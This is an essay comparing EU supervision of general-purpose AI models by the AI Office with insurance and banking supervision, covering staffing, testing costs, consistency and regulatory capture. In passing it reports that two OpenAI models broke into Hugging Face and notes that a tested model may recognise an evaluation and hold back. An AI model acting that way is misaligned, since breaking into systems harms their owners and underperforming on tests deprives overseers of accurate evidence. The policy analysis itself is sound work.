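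Insurers pay for much of the supervision that national authorities carry out. Italy's IVASS, for example, deals only with insurance. It has somewhat under 400 staff and oversees nearly 90 Italian insurers, along with a very large number of agents and brokers. Insurers and intermediaries fund it through annual contributions. Estonia's Finantsinspektsioon is smaller, with roughly 100 staff for the country's banks, investment funds and securities markets as well as its ten or so insurers. The companies it supervises also fund it through fees.

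Fees let a supervisor grow with its industry without competing for tax money. Model providers pay no such fee under the AI Act, so the AI Office competes with every other use of the EU budget. The Commission does charge the largest online platforms for supervision under the Digital Services Act, up to 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income. If a similar fee applied to AI models, a company with an annual profit of €50 billion would pay at most €25 million a year. A developer that made a loss would pay nothing, however capable its models, so a profit-based fee would suit this industry badly. Fees can also make a supervisor too attentive to the companies that pay them.

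### Staff per company

A simple division suggests that the AI Office is better staffed for its task than its critics claim. The first row of the table uses the twelve developers that Epoch AI counted above the compute threshold, plus DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The second row uses all providers known to be in contact with the office: the 21 that signed the whole Code of Practice, xAI, Meta, and the more than 30 others that, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, received requests about training data. This row assumes that the groups hardly overlap.

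| Supervisor | Staff | Companies | Staff per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, safety unit | 38 | 14 developers of systemic-risk models | 2.7 |
| AI Office, safety and compliance units | 72 | At least 53 providers of general-purpose models | 1.4 at most |
| IVASS | Under 400 | Nearly 90 Italian insurers | About 4 |
| EIOPA | 222 | More than 2,000 insurers | About 0.1 |

EIOPA's ratio means little because national supervisors do the daily work. No comparable figure exists for Estonia, whose officials divide their time between several industries. If a tenth of them worked on insurers' finances, each insurer would have about one official, but the authority could lose its only expert on a subject when one person retired.

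The AI Office and IVASS differ more in real capacity than in their ratios. Most of the insurers IVASS supervises change little from year to year, so it can spend very little time on a stable company and send a team to a troubled one. Nearly all the companies the AI Office supervises are large, and they replace their leading models within months. If each of the planned cases against OpenAI and Anthropic needed eight people from the safety unit, only 22 would remain for all other developers.

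Insurance supervisors also rely on professionals they do not employ. Solvency II requires every insurer to have an actuarial function that checks its calculations, and outside auditors examine its accounts. They usually catch simple mistakes before a supervisor reviews the figures. No established profession does the same for reports on AI models. The Code of Practice provides for outside evaluators in some cases, but there are few of them, and the AI Office hires from the same small group.

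### One team or many

The shortage of specialists is a strong argument for a single AI Office. If each of the 27 member states wanted a safety unit of 38 people, they would need 1,026 people in total. Europe does not have that many available experts, and the countries would mostly hire them from each other. Each company would also have to explain the same model to 27 national authorities. In a single office, a specialist who finds a flaw in one developer's biological tests can quickly check the next developer's report for the same flaw.

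Because a single AI Office supervises general-purpose AI for the whole EU, a vacancy there affects every member state. The unit responsible for systemic-risk models had no permanent head for about 18 months, which left all member states without a permanent chief supervisor for those models. A similar vacancy at Estonia's insurance authority would affect about ten insurers and their customers, but not supervision in Italy. A cut in the EU budget would likewise reduce AI supervision for all 27 countries.

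National insurance supervisors have knowledge that would be hard to gather in one place. An insurer that covers car accidents in Italy needs to predict what Italian courts will award an injured passenger, and those courts use published tables to value injuries. An official at IVASS, the Italian supervisor, can recognise a reserve based on outdated tables, but an equally good actuary in Frankfurt might not know that the tables exist. Large language models vary much less by country than insurance claims do, so the AI Office loses little by working from Brussels, though it may need local help with some tasks, such as judging manipulation in a less widely spoken language.

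Small insurance authorities know their local market but may have nobody who can examine an internal model in detail or assess the risk of a cyberattack on many policyholders at once. Colleges and joint inspections let them use specialists from other authorities, and some reformers want permanent EU-level expert centres to provide the same help. Such help works best when a supervisor already suspects a problem, because an authority without a modelling specialist may not know that it should ask for one.

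### What a supervisor can check for itself

An insurance supervisor can often test a company's figures using little more than a spreadsheet. Serious motor claims take years to settle, so insurers report how much they have paid for each past year's accidents. Suppose that by the end of 2025 an insurer has paid €60 million for accidents that happened in 2024. If payments at that stage have usually made up two thirds of the final cost, the total should be about €90 million, and the insurer needs a reserve of about €30 million. If it has set aside only €20 million, officials can ask why its reserve is about €10 million short.

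The method can fail if repair costs suddenly rise, making the past a poor guide, or if the company's data is unreliable, as EIOPA's assessment of Euroins Romania illustrated. But both sides accept the basic calculation, and officials can check the data by inspecting a sample of claim files.

Testing a model for dangerous abilities is much less settled. Evaluators have to choose tasks that can safely stand in for the real danger, such as questions about laboratory methods in place of growing a pathogen. They also need the right access to the model, the computing power to run it, and enough skill to get its best performance. Even then, a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers prompted it badly, or that the model recognised the test and held back.

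The evaluators also need a threshold at which a score becomes unacceptable. FAR.AI's group started work on the CBRN thresholds only in 2026, so officials may spend the first years of enforcement judging results against unfinished limits.

Rare failures are particularly expensive to test for. If a model behaves well in all *n* independent runs, evaluators can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a claim that it fails less than once in 1,000 runs, they need about 3,000 runs without a failure. If each run cost €20 in computing and staff time, one such test would cost €60,000. The average €500,000 a year for each type of risk would pay for eight tests, leaving €20,000 to design them. Evaluators would have to repeat the tests for each new model.

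The evidence attached to a model report cannot replace such a test. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, the required minimum of five random samples has only about a 5% chance of including at least one example (1 − 0.99⁵). The samples help officials judge whether a test was sensible, but officials can learn very little from them about how often rare behaviour occurs.

The Commission can run tests itself, but until August 2026 it could only test models that providers chose to share. Anthropic, for example, offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which also supports the Commission. The Commission can now demand access, but evaluating the largest models may still mean using the provider's servers and having its engineers explain how the models work. The open letter that Uuk summarised calls for independent verification of companies' claims. To do this, the AI Office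 would need its own secure computing facilities and people to run them, as well as staff who read reports.

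## Consistent treatment and missed errors

Supervisors in 16 of the 27 member states have approved internal models, according to EIOPA (2025), and the groups that use such models write about 53% of Europe's insurance premiums. Because an insurer's model determines its capital requirement, two insurers with the same risks may hold different amounts of capital if one has a stricter supervisor. Their customers are then not equally protected, even if they bought the same policy at the same price.

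### Twenty models and one portfolio

EIOPA and the national supervisors look for such differences by having many insurers run their internal models on the same imaginary bonds, shares and buildings. Each insurer reports how much value these assets would lose in the one-in-200-year event that Solvency II capital has to cover. Dividing that loss by the assets' starting value gives a "risk charge" that officials can compare across models. To come closer to a real balance sheet, the study combines some portfolios with simplified debts to policyholders, leaving net assets of about 13% of total assets, the European average.

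EIOPA's *YE2022 Comparative Study on Market and Credit Risk Modelling* (2024) covered 20 insurers from seven member states, mainly large international groups. Even in the middle half of the results, the highest and lowest predicted losses were 3.8 to 9.7 percentage points apart, depending on the portfolio. For an insurer with €10 billion in assets and €1.3 billion in net assets, that gap would be €380 million to €970 million, or 29% to 75% of its net assets.

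Actual capital requirements may differ less, because the study leaves out tax, other kinds of risk and the insurer's ability to share losses with policyholders. Nine of the insurers use models that include a correction for volatile bond prices that moves with the market. Their results nearly agreed when assets and debts fell due at about the same time, so much of their disagreement came from how they treat a mismatch in timing.

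The models also differed on government bonds. They broadly agreed on German, Dutch, Austrian, French and Belgian bonds but were further apart on Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Italian ones. Two insurers had no risk charge for government bonds and instead regularly checked whether a shortage of cash could force them to sell.

The study compares insurers' models, not supervisors' decisions. EIOPA does not break the results down by country, so some of the spread could be among insurers with the same supervisor. But national supervisors had approved every model in the sample, so together they had accepted the whole range. The standard formula usually gave a charge near or below those of the lowest quarter of the models, so the results do not suggest that insurers use internal models mainly to save capital.

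The differences between insurers' models have persisted. The first study of this kind, carried out in 2016 and 2017, found significant variation, according to Mondaq's *EIOPA publishes first comparative study on market and credit risk modelling*. The latest, which EIOPA (2026) published in April, covers 22 insurers and again found "moderate to significant dispersion" in some results. Esposito (2026), in *EIOPA's Year-End 2024 Study on Market and Credit Risk Confirms the Need*, adds that the models' results still differ most for lower-rated corporate bonds and some governments' debt. The sample and method have changed over the years, so these studies cannot show whether the differences have narrowed a little.

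### One model and two supervisors

The European Court of Auditors' *EIOPA made an important contribution to supervision and stability* (2018) is older, mainly covering 2015 to 2017, but it gives better evidence about the supervisors themselves. It describes an internal model that one national supervisor had approved. A second supervisor, due to take over the model so that it could cover the whole insurance group, first demanded significant improvements. EIOPA tried to mediate and failed, and the insurer went on using the model only in the first country. Both supervisors were judging the same model, so differences between companies cannot explain their disagreement.

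The auditors found the same unevenness more widely. Some supervisors set very strict conditions for approval, while several did not clearly tell insurers which modelling practices were unacceptable. Several supervisors also lacked the staff and expertise to supervise models adequately. At the time, 17 authorities supervised 212 internal models, and EIOPA's team for internal models had three full-time staff.

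EIOPA could not easily find out how large the differences were. From 2015 it asked for full information on the models of the five largest groups, which held 47% of the assets that internal models covered. More than three years later it still did not have enough information on any of them. At least two national supervisors thought EIOPA was exceeding its mandate, whereas several others wanted it to do much more. In 2016 one supervisor did give EIOPA full information on a large group's model and asked for help, but EIOPA declined because the case was not among its priorities.

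Some of what the audit criticised has since changed. It found that EIOPA had given each authority in the audit's sample more than 30 recommendations, in no order of priority, and had no system for tracking them. EIOPA now publishes follow-ups to its peer reviews. The June 2026 follow-up covers product oversight, the rules that require insurers to design policies to suit their customers. Mondaq reports that supervisors had made significant progress in directing their work at the largest risks, but less in their methods and internal organisation. The remaining gaps, such as weak internal guidance, affected only a few authorities.

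Other problems have persisted. The auditors reported that some supervisors withheld ORSA reports from other members of the same college, and EIOPA's guidelines on sharing group ORSAs will apply only from January 2027. In 2025, EIOPA still described a "wide variation in supervisory outcomes" on internal models. It also complained that colleges do not always give its views on models due weight, because the law does not count it among the supervisors that decide. EIOPA was asking for a bigger role when it wrote this, but its comparative studies and the auditors' findings also support its account.

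Even when supervisors agree on a problem, they may respond differently. EIOPA reviewed credit protection insurance, which repays a loan if the borrower dies or can no longer work, and found shortcomings in several countries. Each national supervisor was responsible for its own follow-up, and customers saw tangible improvements only where that follow-up was strong.

### Differences that fit the market

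Some variation is useful. EIOPA builds its test portfolios to resemble what insurers in each country own. The Italian portfolio is 56% Italian government bonds, while the German one is 14% German government bonds and 60% corporate bonds. IVASS therefore has good reason to be demanding about how a model treats Italian government debt, and BaFin about how it treats corporate defaults. Variety also benefits the whole market, because if every insurer used the same model, they might all try to sell the same assets in a crisis. So EIOPA warns against treating the average result as a target.

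To separate the two kinds of difference, one can ask whether a difference would remain if both supervisors were looking at the same company. Different expectations about hail in Italy and Finland would disappear, because both supervisors would use the weather where the insured property is. The disagreement over the model that only one country accepted would remain, and so would a difference in legal powers. If one authority can freeze a failing insurer's assets and another cannot, customers' protection depends on where the insurer got its licence, which has little to do with the risk. EIOPA also found that countries had written the product oversight rules into national law inconsistently.

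The test is harder to apply to priorities. The European Court of Auditors found that several supervisors ranked insurers partly by their importance to national financial stability. That is sensible for an authority that answers to its own parliament, but it puts an insurer that sells almost entirely abroad near the bottom of the list. The auditors thought this gave insurers a reason to move to a country with such a ranking and sell mainly elsewhere. Supervision of the European market as a whole can therefore have a gap even when each national ranking suits its local market.

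A customer's protection can depend as much on the insurer's legal structure as on the country. Someone who buys life insurance from a foreign insurer's branch may be covered by the guarantee scheme in the insurer's home country, but a neighbour who buys an identical policy from the same insurer's local subsidiary is not covered by that scheme.

### One office and many providers

The AI Office can treat two similar providers differently, even though having a single supervisor avoids the disagreements that can arise between national insurance supervisors such as Italy's IVASS and Germany's BaFin. The clearest risk comes from the Commission's promise to trust signatories of the Code of Practice more and question other providers more closely.

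The office has a fair reason to ask non-signatories more questions. A signatory has agreed to supply a model report with known contents, so officials can check it against the code. Meta has not signed, so officials must first work out whether its own way of showing compliance is adequate. The extra questions make up for missing information and need not be a penalty. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so the office should be able to read xAI's risk assessments like any other signatory's and ask its additional questions about copyright and documentation.

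Christoph argues that if the office visibly applies the distinction between signatories and non-signatories, more providers will also have a reason to sign the code, and Meta would have to choose between accepting it and facing heavier scrutiny. The number of questions a provider gets would then depend partly on the office's wish to promote its code. The office would treat two companies with equally dangerous models differently because one has promised to follow the code, even if neither has yet shown that it keeps its promises.

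Trust in signatories would do the most damage if it led officials to check their models less thoroughly. If two developers make the same mistake in their cyberattack tests and officials examine only the non-signatory's tests closely, they will correct one model and leave the other on the market uncorrected. Officials can reasonably excuse a signatory from explaining its method from scratch, but signing is very weak evidence that a particular test was sound.

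So far, signing the code has not spared companies from close scrutiny. The Commission reportedly plans proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the whole code. The office also had reasons besides a missing signature for questioning more than 30 companies about their training data. This is still weak evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins that no supervisor could ignore. A better test will be how the Commission handles the incidents at other companies that Virkkunen said she knew of. If it pursues only the companies that were most open, others will learn to disclose less.

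Signatories may also accept different levels of risk. Insurers use different models, but all of them calculate capital for the same one-in-200-year loss. AI providers propose both their own measurements and their own limits for acceptable risk. Two signatories with equally capable models could therefore both meet their commitments while one accepts far more risk than the other. The AI Office holds all their reports, so it can compare these limits more easily than any national authority could. It could also have every provider run the same test under the same conditions, as EIOPA does with insurers.

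### National authorities for most AI systems

Treatment can still differ between countries under the AI Act, because it leaves most AI systems to national authorities. Many governments were late in preparing for this. Each had until 2 August 2025 to tell the Commission its single contact point for market surveillance, which means checking products already on sale. Only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report that cites a European Parliament briefing.

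More countries may have named a contact point since then, and having one is only a rough sign of readiness. A government can name a contact point without giving it staff, or have a working authority but be slow with the paperwork. The delay also does limited harm for now, because the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply only from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028.

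Some duties already apply, though. Since August 2026, a shop that uses cameras to read customers' emotions and show them matching advertisements has had to put up a notice. The AI Omnibus moved supervision of some systems to the AI Office, but not of these cameras, so a chain with shops in ten countries could be inspected in one and not in another.

Insurers fall under both systems. The AI Act treats AI for assessing risks and setting prices in life and health insurance as high-risk (Actuarial Association of Europe, 2026). On 13 April 2026, EIOPA's chair, Petra Hielkema, wrote to the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission to ask for changes. EIOPA's Board of Supervisors had agreed the letter in March, and EIOPA published it on 14 April as *Letter to EU institutions on AI Act and EU Insurance legislation proposal* (2026).

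EIOPA expects supervision to become inconsistent if some member states give insurers' AI to an authority other than the insurance supervisor, according to Mondaq. An official who knows insurance may see at once why a life insurer charges a 60-year-old more than a 30-year-old, while an official from a general product safety body may suspect discrimination, or may miss a real case of it because the mathematics is unfamiliar. The industry association Insurance Europe has also warned that one authority could apply the AI Act and another the insurance rules to the same company, according to Actuarial Post's *Call for greater clarity on EIOPAs opinion on AI*.

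Another question in the letter is what counts as AI. Insurers have used generalized linear models (GLMs) since the 1980s. In a simple version, a life insurer multiplies a basic premium by one factor for age and another for smoking. According to MLex's *Insurers seek to exclude their risk-assessment models from EU's AI Act* (2026), EIOPA argues that such models are not autonomous and should fall outside the Act. Without a clear answer, one country could apply the high-risk rules to a model that another treats as ordinary statistics.

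EIOPA returned to the subject in July with a *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026). GAMs, or generalized additive models, extend GLMs to fit curves, such as a risk that rises slowly until age 50 and steeply afterwards. An exclusion would make treatment more uniform, and it seems reasonable for a formula that any actuary can read. But a simple formula can also produce an unfair price, and customers would depend on insurance law to prevent it. EIOPA also has an interest in the outcome, because both requests would keep insurers' pricing with the national supervisors that sit on its Board. The Actuarial Association of Europe, which supports the letter, represents the profession that builds these models.

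### When a supervisor misses a flaw

Under national supervision, several authorities may notice the same problem, an advantage that a measure of consistency does not capture. The European Court of Auditors describes an insurer that was growing fast abroad with unusually low premiums. Several host supervisors noticed and went to EIOPA. The home supervisor had given the company low priority because its customers lived elsewhere. After EIOPA pressed it to investigate, the home supervisor found that the insurer was not viable and did not meet its capital requirements, and the company lost its authorisation for new business.

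In another case in the audit, a home supervisor accepted an insurer's manager as fit for the job despite evidence to the contrary, and the supervisor of a country where the insurer wanted to sell objected. EIOPA shared the concern and tried to mediate, but failed. In June 2018, it had still not opened a breach procedure.

Suppose a company's risk report contains a serious flaw. A single supervisor has a 0.6 chance of spotting it and, if it does, a 0.9 chance of acting. A correction requires both, so its chance is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

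If three supervisors read the report independently, each with the same 0.6 chance of spotting the flaw, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4³, or 0.064. The chance that at least one spots it is therefore 0.936. But only the home supervisor can act, and when the flaw is spotted it does so with a probability of 0.5, perhaps because it doubts the others' judgement or fears a lawsuit. The chance of a correction is then 0.468, lower than with one supervisor, even though the flaw is more likely to be spotted.

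The result is worse if the three supervisors are not independent. If they all read the same report and miss the same things, the second and third add nothing, and the chance falls to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

| Arrangement | Chance that someone spots the flaw | Chance of action once spotted | Chance of a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Three independent supervisors, only the home supervisor can act | 0.936 | 0.5 | 0.468 |
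| Three supervisors that miss the same things, only the home supervisor can act | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

With three independent readers, the home supervisor would need to act in only about 58% of cases to match the single supervisor. If it acted in 90% of cases, the chance of a correction would rise to 0.84, far above what one reader could achieve. Binding mediation, available from January 2027, could therefore improve national supervision more than a fourth reader would.

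The probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured them for the AI Office or any college. The example also ignores false alarms. If each supervisor wrongly objects to a sound report 10% of the time, three independent supervisors will produce at least one wrong objection in 27% of cases, and someone has to deal with it. The example also ignores delay, and a correction after two years may come too late.

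Whether a home supervisor acts on a flaw may also depend on how many other supervisors have noticed it. The European Court of Auditors found that EIOPA's platforms put home supervisors under peer pressure, so a home supervisor may be more willing to act when three colleagues agree than when one complains. A host supervisor can sometimes protect its own market without waiting for the home supervisor. The example also counts every flaw equally, however many people it affects.

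The AI Office resembles the single supervisor in the table, but its weakness in the summer of 2026 was in detecting problems. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, then complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, as 高 reports. No second authority was reading the same reports as the AI Office, so none could ask why they didn't mention the break-in.

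Some outsiders can partly fill that role. Besides the channel for companies that build on other firms' models, the Commission has opened a complaints tool for the public and a confidential tool for whistleblowers who work with model providers. The public tool covers matters in the AI Office's exclusive remit. Whistleblowers are especially useful because their knowledge does not come from the model report, so they may know about a failed test that the company left out. Another expert who reads the same report may well overlook what the office overlooked.

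## Capture by industry and pressure from governments

A supervisor that finds a serious flaw in a risk report may let it pass for a good reason, such as weak evidence. It may also do so because it has been captured, meaning that it has come to serve the companies it supervises or the politicians who protect them. Capture can happen without bribery, and the officials involved may not notice it.

Officials may go easy on a company they hope to work for, or adopt its view of the risks because it supplies most of their information. An industry can lobby for weak rules, which leave even an honest supervisor with little to enforce. A government may want to protect a company that employs many of its voters, or may threaten a foreign supervisor that investigates one of its companies.

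A safeguard against one kind of influence may be useless against another. Moving supervision from a national capital to Brussels, for instance, weakens the supervisor's ties to national politicians, but it still depends on the companies it supervises for information.

### Why a small industry can outweigh the public

Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually obtain the regulation they want and benefit most from it. ProMarket (2021), an online magazine on competition and regulation, traces his reasoning to the economist Mancur Olson. A few producers with a lot at stake can organise easily, whereas millions of consumers with little at stake individually usually do not.

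Stigler tested the idea on trucks, which had begun to take freight from the railways. By the early 1930s every American state limited their weight. The limits were stricter where railway journeys were short, because trucks competed best over short distances. They were looser where many farmers owned trucks. These two factors and road quality explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

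Stigler wrote mainly about how industries shape rules, not about how officials handle cases. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. A later ProMarket essay says he overclaims. The AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models are hard to explain as something the developers wanted, and Meta refused even to sign the accompanying code. But his point about small groups with large stakes fits AI well. About a dozen companies make the most capable models, and one decision could cost any of them billions, while a single European customer has little reason to study a model report.

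*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models a legislature that relies on an agency to find out how efficient a company is. If the agency hides that the company is efficient, the legislature overestimates the company's costs and pays it too much. The company can therefore offer officials something for their silence, such as a future job. The legislature's best response is to reduce what the company gains from that silence, even if this weakens the company's incentive to cut costs.

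Laffont and Tirole stress that the group willing to pay the most does not automatically win in their model. An industry has more power when it benefits from the government's ignorance, because a friendly agency only has to withhold information from the government.

Under Solvency II, an insurer's own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA) does not set its capital requirement, so the insurer gains little if its supervisor overlooks a frank passage in the report. An AI developer has much more at stake, because a careful reading of its model report could, in an extreme case, lead the AI Office to force the developer's main product off the European market.

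### What a central supervisor changes

A central supervisor has fewer ties to local companies, but it may also know less about them. *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* (Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2017) models this trade-off for a system in which a central supervisor makes the decisions and local supervisors collect the information.

Each bank in the model invests one euro, of which its owners supply a share *k* and insured depositors the rest. The bank chooses *q*, the probability that its investments succeed. Safer investments pay less, so a successful bank receives *R* − ½*cq*, where *R* and *c* are constants. The owners lose only their own share if the bank fails, so they choose

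q = (R − (1 − k)) / c.

A supervisor that also counts the social cost of a failure, *L* per euro of deposits, would prefer

q = (R + (1 − k)(L − 1)) / c.

Suppose *R* is 2.7, *c* is 3 and *L* is 1. A bank funded 10% by its own capital chooses a 60% chance of success, and one funded 40% by its own capital chooses 70%. The supervisor would prefer 90% for both.

The local supervisor has to put in effort to find out what a bank has chosen. Intervening is also burdensome for it, and more so if it is close to the bank. A central supervisor that finds intervening less burdensome sets stricter standards and acts against more banks. But the local supervisor still collects the information, and it may put in less effort because it now expects its findings to lead to interventions that it opposes.

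Overall risk can therefore rise or fall, as Carletti and colleagues concluded in the 2016 version of the paper. If the local supervisor used to detect 60% of weak banks and act on half of those, it dealt with 30% of all weak banks. A central supervisor that acts on every weak bank detected would deal with fewer if local detection fell below 30%.

EIOPA's new power of binding mediation resembles this arrangement, because EIOPA can order the home supervisor to act, but that supervisor will still hold most of the information. The AI Office has no local supervisors, but it gets much of its information from the providers. A provider that expects a severe response has a reason to look less hard for problems or to describe them vaguely. Carletti and colleagues suggest collecting information directly as one remedy, and the AI Office can do this by testing models itself.

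Companies can also reorganise in response to a new supervisor. In the model in *Multinational Banks and Supranational Supervision* (Calzolari, Colliard and Loranth, 2019), a supranational supervisor solves the coordination problems between national supervisors, but multinational banks change their legal structure in response. Insurers could do the same, because the choice between a branch and a subsidiary determines which authorities supervise the business.

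### Two examiners for the same bank

The best evidence on lenient local supervisors comes from American banks licensed by a state. Under a 1994 law, state and federal examiners take turns examining many of these banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Because the rotation is fixed, a bank cannot pick the easier examiner when it is in trouble.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that US federal and state examiners gave the same banks from 1996 to 2010, on a scale from 1 (sound) to 5 (in severe trouble). Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades, including 69% of those to 3 or worse, but 45% of the upgrades. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

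Under federal examiners, banks reported more bad loans and lower profits and held more capital, but their lending did not grow more slowly. When the gap between a bank's federal and state ratings was one standard deviation wider, the bank was 40% more likely to become a "problem bank", rated 4 or 5. This does not prove that leniency caused the banks' problems, and Agarwal and colleagues wrote in the published 2014 version only that inconsistent supervision "may" make rules less effective.

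The study also examined what made state examiners more lenient. The table shows how much the gap between state and federal ratings widened when each factor changed by one standard deviation.

| Change | Increase in state leniency relative to federal examiners |
|---|---|
| Higher local unemployment | About 50% |
| Larger bank | About 30% |
| Weaker growth in house prices | About 20% |
| Less spending on training examiners | About 10% |

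State examiners were most lenient when the local economy was weak, which is when banks are most likely to need correction. Their leniency towards large banks is harder to interpret, because large banks employ more people and pay higher fees but are also more complex to examine.

States whose examiners more often found jobs in finance were less lenient, perhaps because those examiners were more skilled. This result does not support the common suspicion about the "revolving door", the movement of staff between supervisors and the companies they supervise. However, Agarwal and colleagues' 2012 draft had listed capture by industry as one explanation for the differences between states, so the finding may depend on how one measures capture.

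A federal supervisor can also be weak. Washington Mutual, a bank with $300 billion in assets, failed in 2008. Its federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), had resisted another federal agency's pressure for tougher action. The bank had paid more than a tenth of the OTS's fee income. Another large lender, Countrywide, had moved to OTS supervision in 2007 after its previous supervisors became stricter.

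### German banks under a new supervisor

In November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks, while smaller ones stayed with national authorities. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) uses this change to compare ECB supervision with national supervision. It follows 43 German banks that calculate their capital needs with their own models, 29 of which moved to the ECB.

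The researchers looked at companies that had borrowed from banks in both groups. If two banks lend to the same company, a change in that company's finances should affect both assessments. Any remaining difference between the groups after 2014 probably comes from the supervisor.

Banks that moved to ECB supervision raised their risk weights by about seven percentage points relative to banks that did not. A risk weight determines how much of a loan counts towards a bank's capital requirement. For a €100 million loan, the increase would add €7 million to risk-weighted assets and, at a minimum capital ratio of 10.5%, about €735,000 to the capital the bank needs. Losses on the loans did not change, so the loans had probably not become riskier.

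Before the move to ECB supervision, the large banks reported risk weights 8.2 percentage points lower than smaller banks for the same borrower, although their losses on those loans were 0.6 percentage points higher. The German authorities accepted these figures. The difference in risk weights disappeared under the ECB. Banks with high losses had received no similar favour, which suggests that the German authorities were influenced more by a bank's size than by a wish to help banks in trouble.

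Central supervision also had drawbacks. The ECB-supervised banks' estimates of borrowers' probability of default became about 6% less spread out, relative to those of the other banks. For less risky loans, their models also became worse at distinguishing good borrowers from bad ones. Haselmann and colleagues conclude that the ECB treats banks more equally but knows less about them. The ECB-supervised banks also cut lending to the same company by about 10% more than the other banks did, and companies that depended on the ECB-supervised banks had lower sales and employment.

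### From banks to insurers and AI models

The German study applies well to large insurers with internal models, which national supervisors also have to approve. A central supervisor would probably reduce any favouritism towards the largest groups. But it might lose more information than the ECB did, because injury and flood claims depend more on local law and conditions than loans to large companies do.

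The American results apply less directly to insurance. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the results could inform proposals for a federal insurance licence in the United States, where only the states supervise insurers. But unlike banks, insurers have no depositors who can withdraw their money overnight, and an underestimated claim may take years to come to light, so a supervisor's leniency may go unnoticed for longer.

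The evidence supports keeping a supervisor at a distance from the economy that depends on the company it supervises, and the AI Office is far from California. But leniency would be harder to detect at the AI Office than it was in the two studies. In both, two supervisors applied the same rules to comparable cases, and later defaults or failures showed which supervisor had been right. The AI Office is the only EU supervisor of these models, and its first cases are still open. The nearest equivalent to those comparisons would be for the AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute to evaluate the same model separately and compare their conclusions.

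### Insurance supervisors close to home

National supervisors can be reluctant to act against a prominent local company. A well-known case from outside insurance involves BaFin, which also supervises Germany's insurers. In 2019, after the Financial Times reported accounting fraud at the payments company Wirecard, BaFin temporarily banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint that named two of the newspaper's journalists. Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion was missing. The European securities authority later criticised BaFin's handling of the case and saw a heightened risk of influence from the German finance ministry, to which BaFin had reported often and in detail.

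In cross-border insurance, a home supervisor can act too slowly even when industry has not captured it. If most of an insurer's customers live abroad, closing it causes lawsuits and job losses at home, while much of the benefit goes to people in other countries. These incentives may help explain the delay over NOVIS in Slovakia, but so might Národná banka Slovenska's stated preference for proceeding step by step. They could also help explain the Bulgarian supervisor's support for Euroins, but it may have believed the group's figures.

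EIOPA's Board of Supervisors is supposed to correct such failures, but its voting members run the authorities that it judges. A member who votes against a colleague may need that colleague's vote later. However, supervisors from host countries have customers to protect, and the Board did issue recommendations against both the Slovak and Bulgarian authorities. EIOPA's founding regulation also offers some protection, because in breach procedures and binding mediation a panel whose members have no interest in the case proposes the decision, though the full Board adopts it.

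The Board is less reliable when it judges its own members' powers. In 2025 EIOPA presented an option under which it would join national authorities in supervising insurers that do more than half their business in other member states and do not belong to a group with a college. Only a few Board members favoured it, and some opposed any change. Their concern about legal risks was legitimate, but the option would also have taken some authority away from most of them.

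In October 2023 EIOPA and its sister authorities for banks and securities markets published non-binding joint criteria for supervisory independence. The criteria cover a supervisor's freedom to make decisions, the appointment and conduct of its leaders and staff, its control over its finances, and its transparency and accountability. They do not apply to the AI Office, but the table uses the same four headings to compare it with the insurance supervisors.

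| Criterion | National insurance supervisors | EIOPA | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Usually made by the authority, though some ministries have oversight | Made by the heads of national authorities | Prepared by officials, made by the Commission |
| Leadership | Often chosen by the government | Chair appointed by the Council after Parliament's approval | Director appointed by the Commission |
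| Money | Often fees from insurers | Contributions from national authorities and the EU | EU budget |
| Accountability | Usually to a national parliament or ministry | To the European Parliament and the Council | To Parliament, through the Commission |

### An office inside the Commission

The AI Office has less formal independence than EIOPA. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, but national governments nominate them, and the Commission has many other goals that can conflict with enforcement. In 2025, trade concerns appear to have delayed a fine against Google over its advertising business. The Commission postponed the fine, reportedly after the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected, but imposed it a few days later, at €2.95 billion.

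The AI Act explicitly requires national authorities to exercise their powers independently and impartially, while the AI Office relies on the Commission's general independence.

The office's daily work also mixes promotion with supervision. In November 2026 the member states' AI Board heard from the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI about getting companies to use AI. According to Uuk, the same meeting covered the growth of European AI companies, market surveillance and banned practices. Officials who want companies to invest in Europe have a reason to avoid upsetting them, although combining the two roles is not improper.

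A separate agency would separate enforcement somewhat from trade policy. But EU case law limits how much discretion legislators can give an agency, so the Commission might still have to adopt the most important decisions. An agency would also have less standing than the Commission in a dispute with a foreign government. If national authorities made up its board, the board could have the same problem as EIOPA's.

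Governments have tried to protect Europe's few AI developers. In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of binding rules for the most general models. France had Mistral AI, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and held shares in it, campaigned against strict rules. The campaign succeeded only in part, because the final Act included binding duties. If the AI Office ever has to restrict a Mistral model, it will face the kind of national interest familiar to insurance supervisors.

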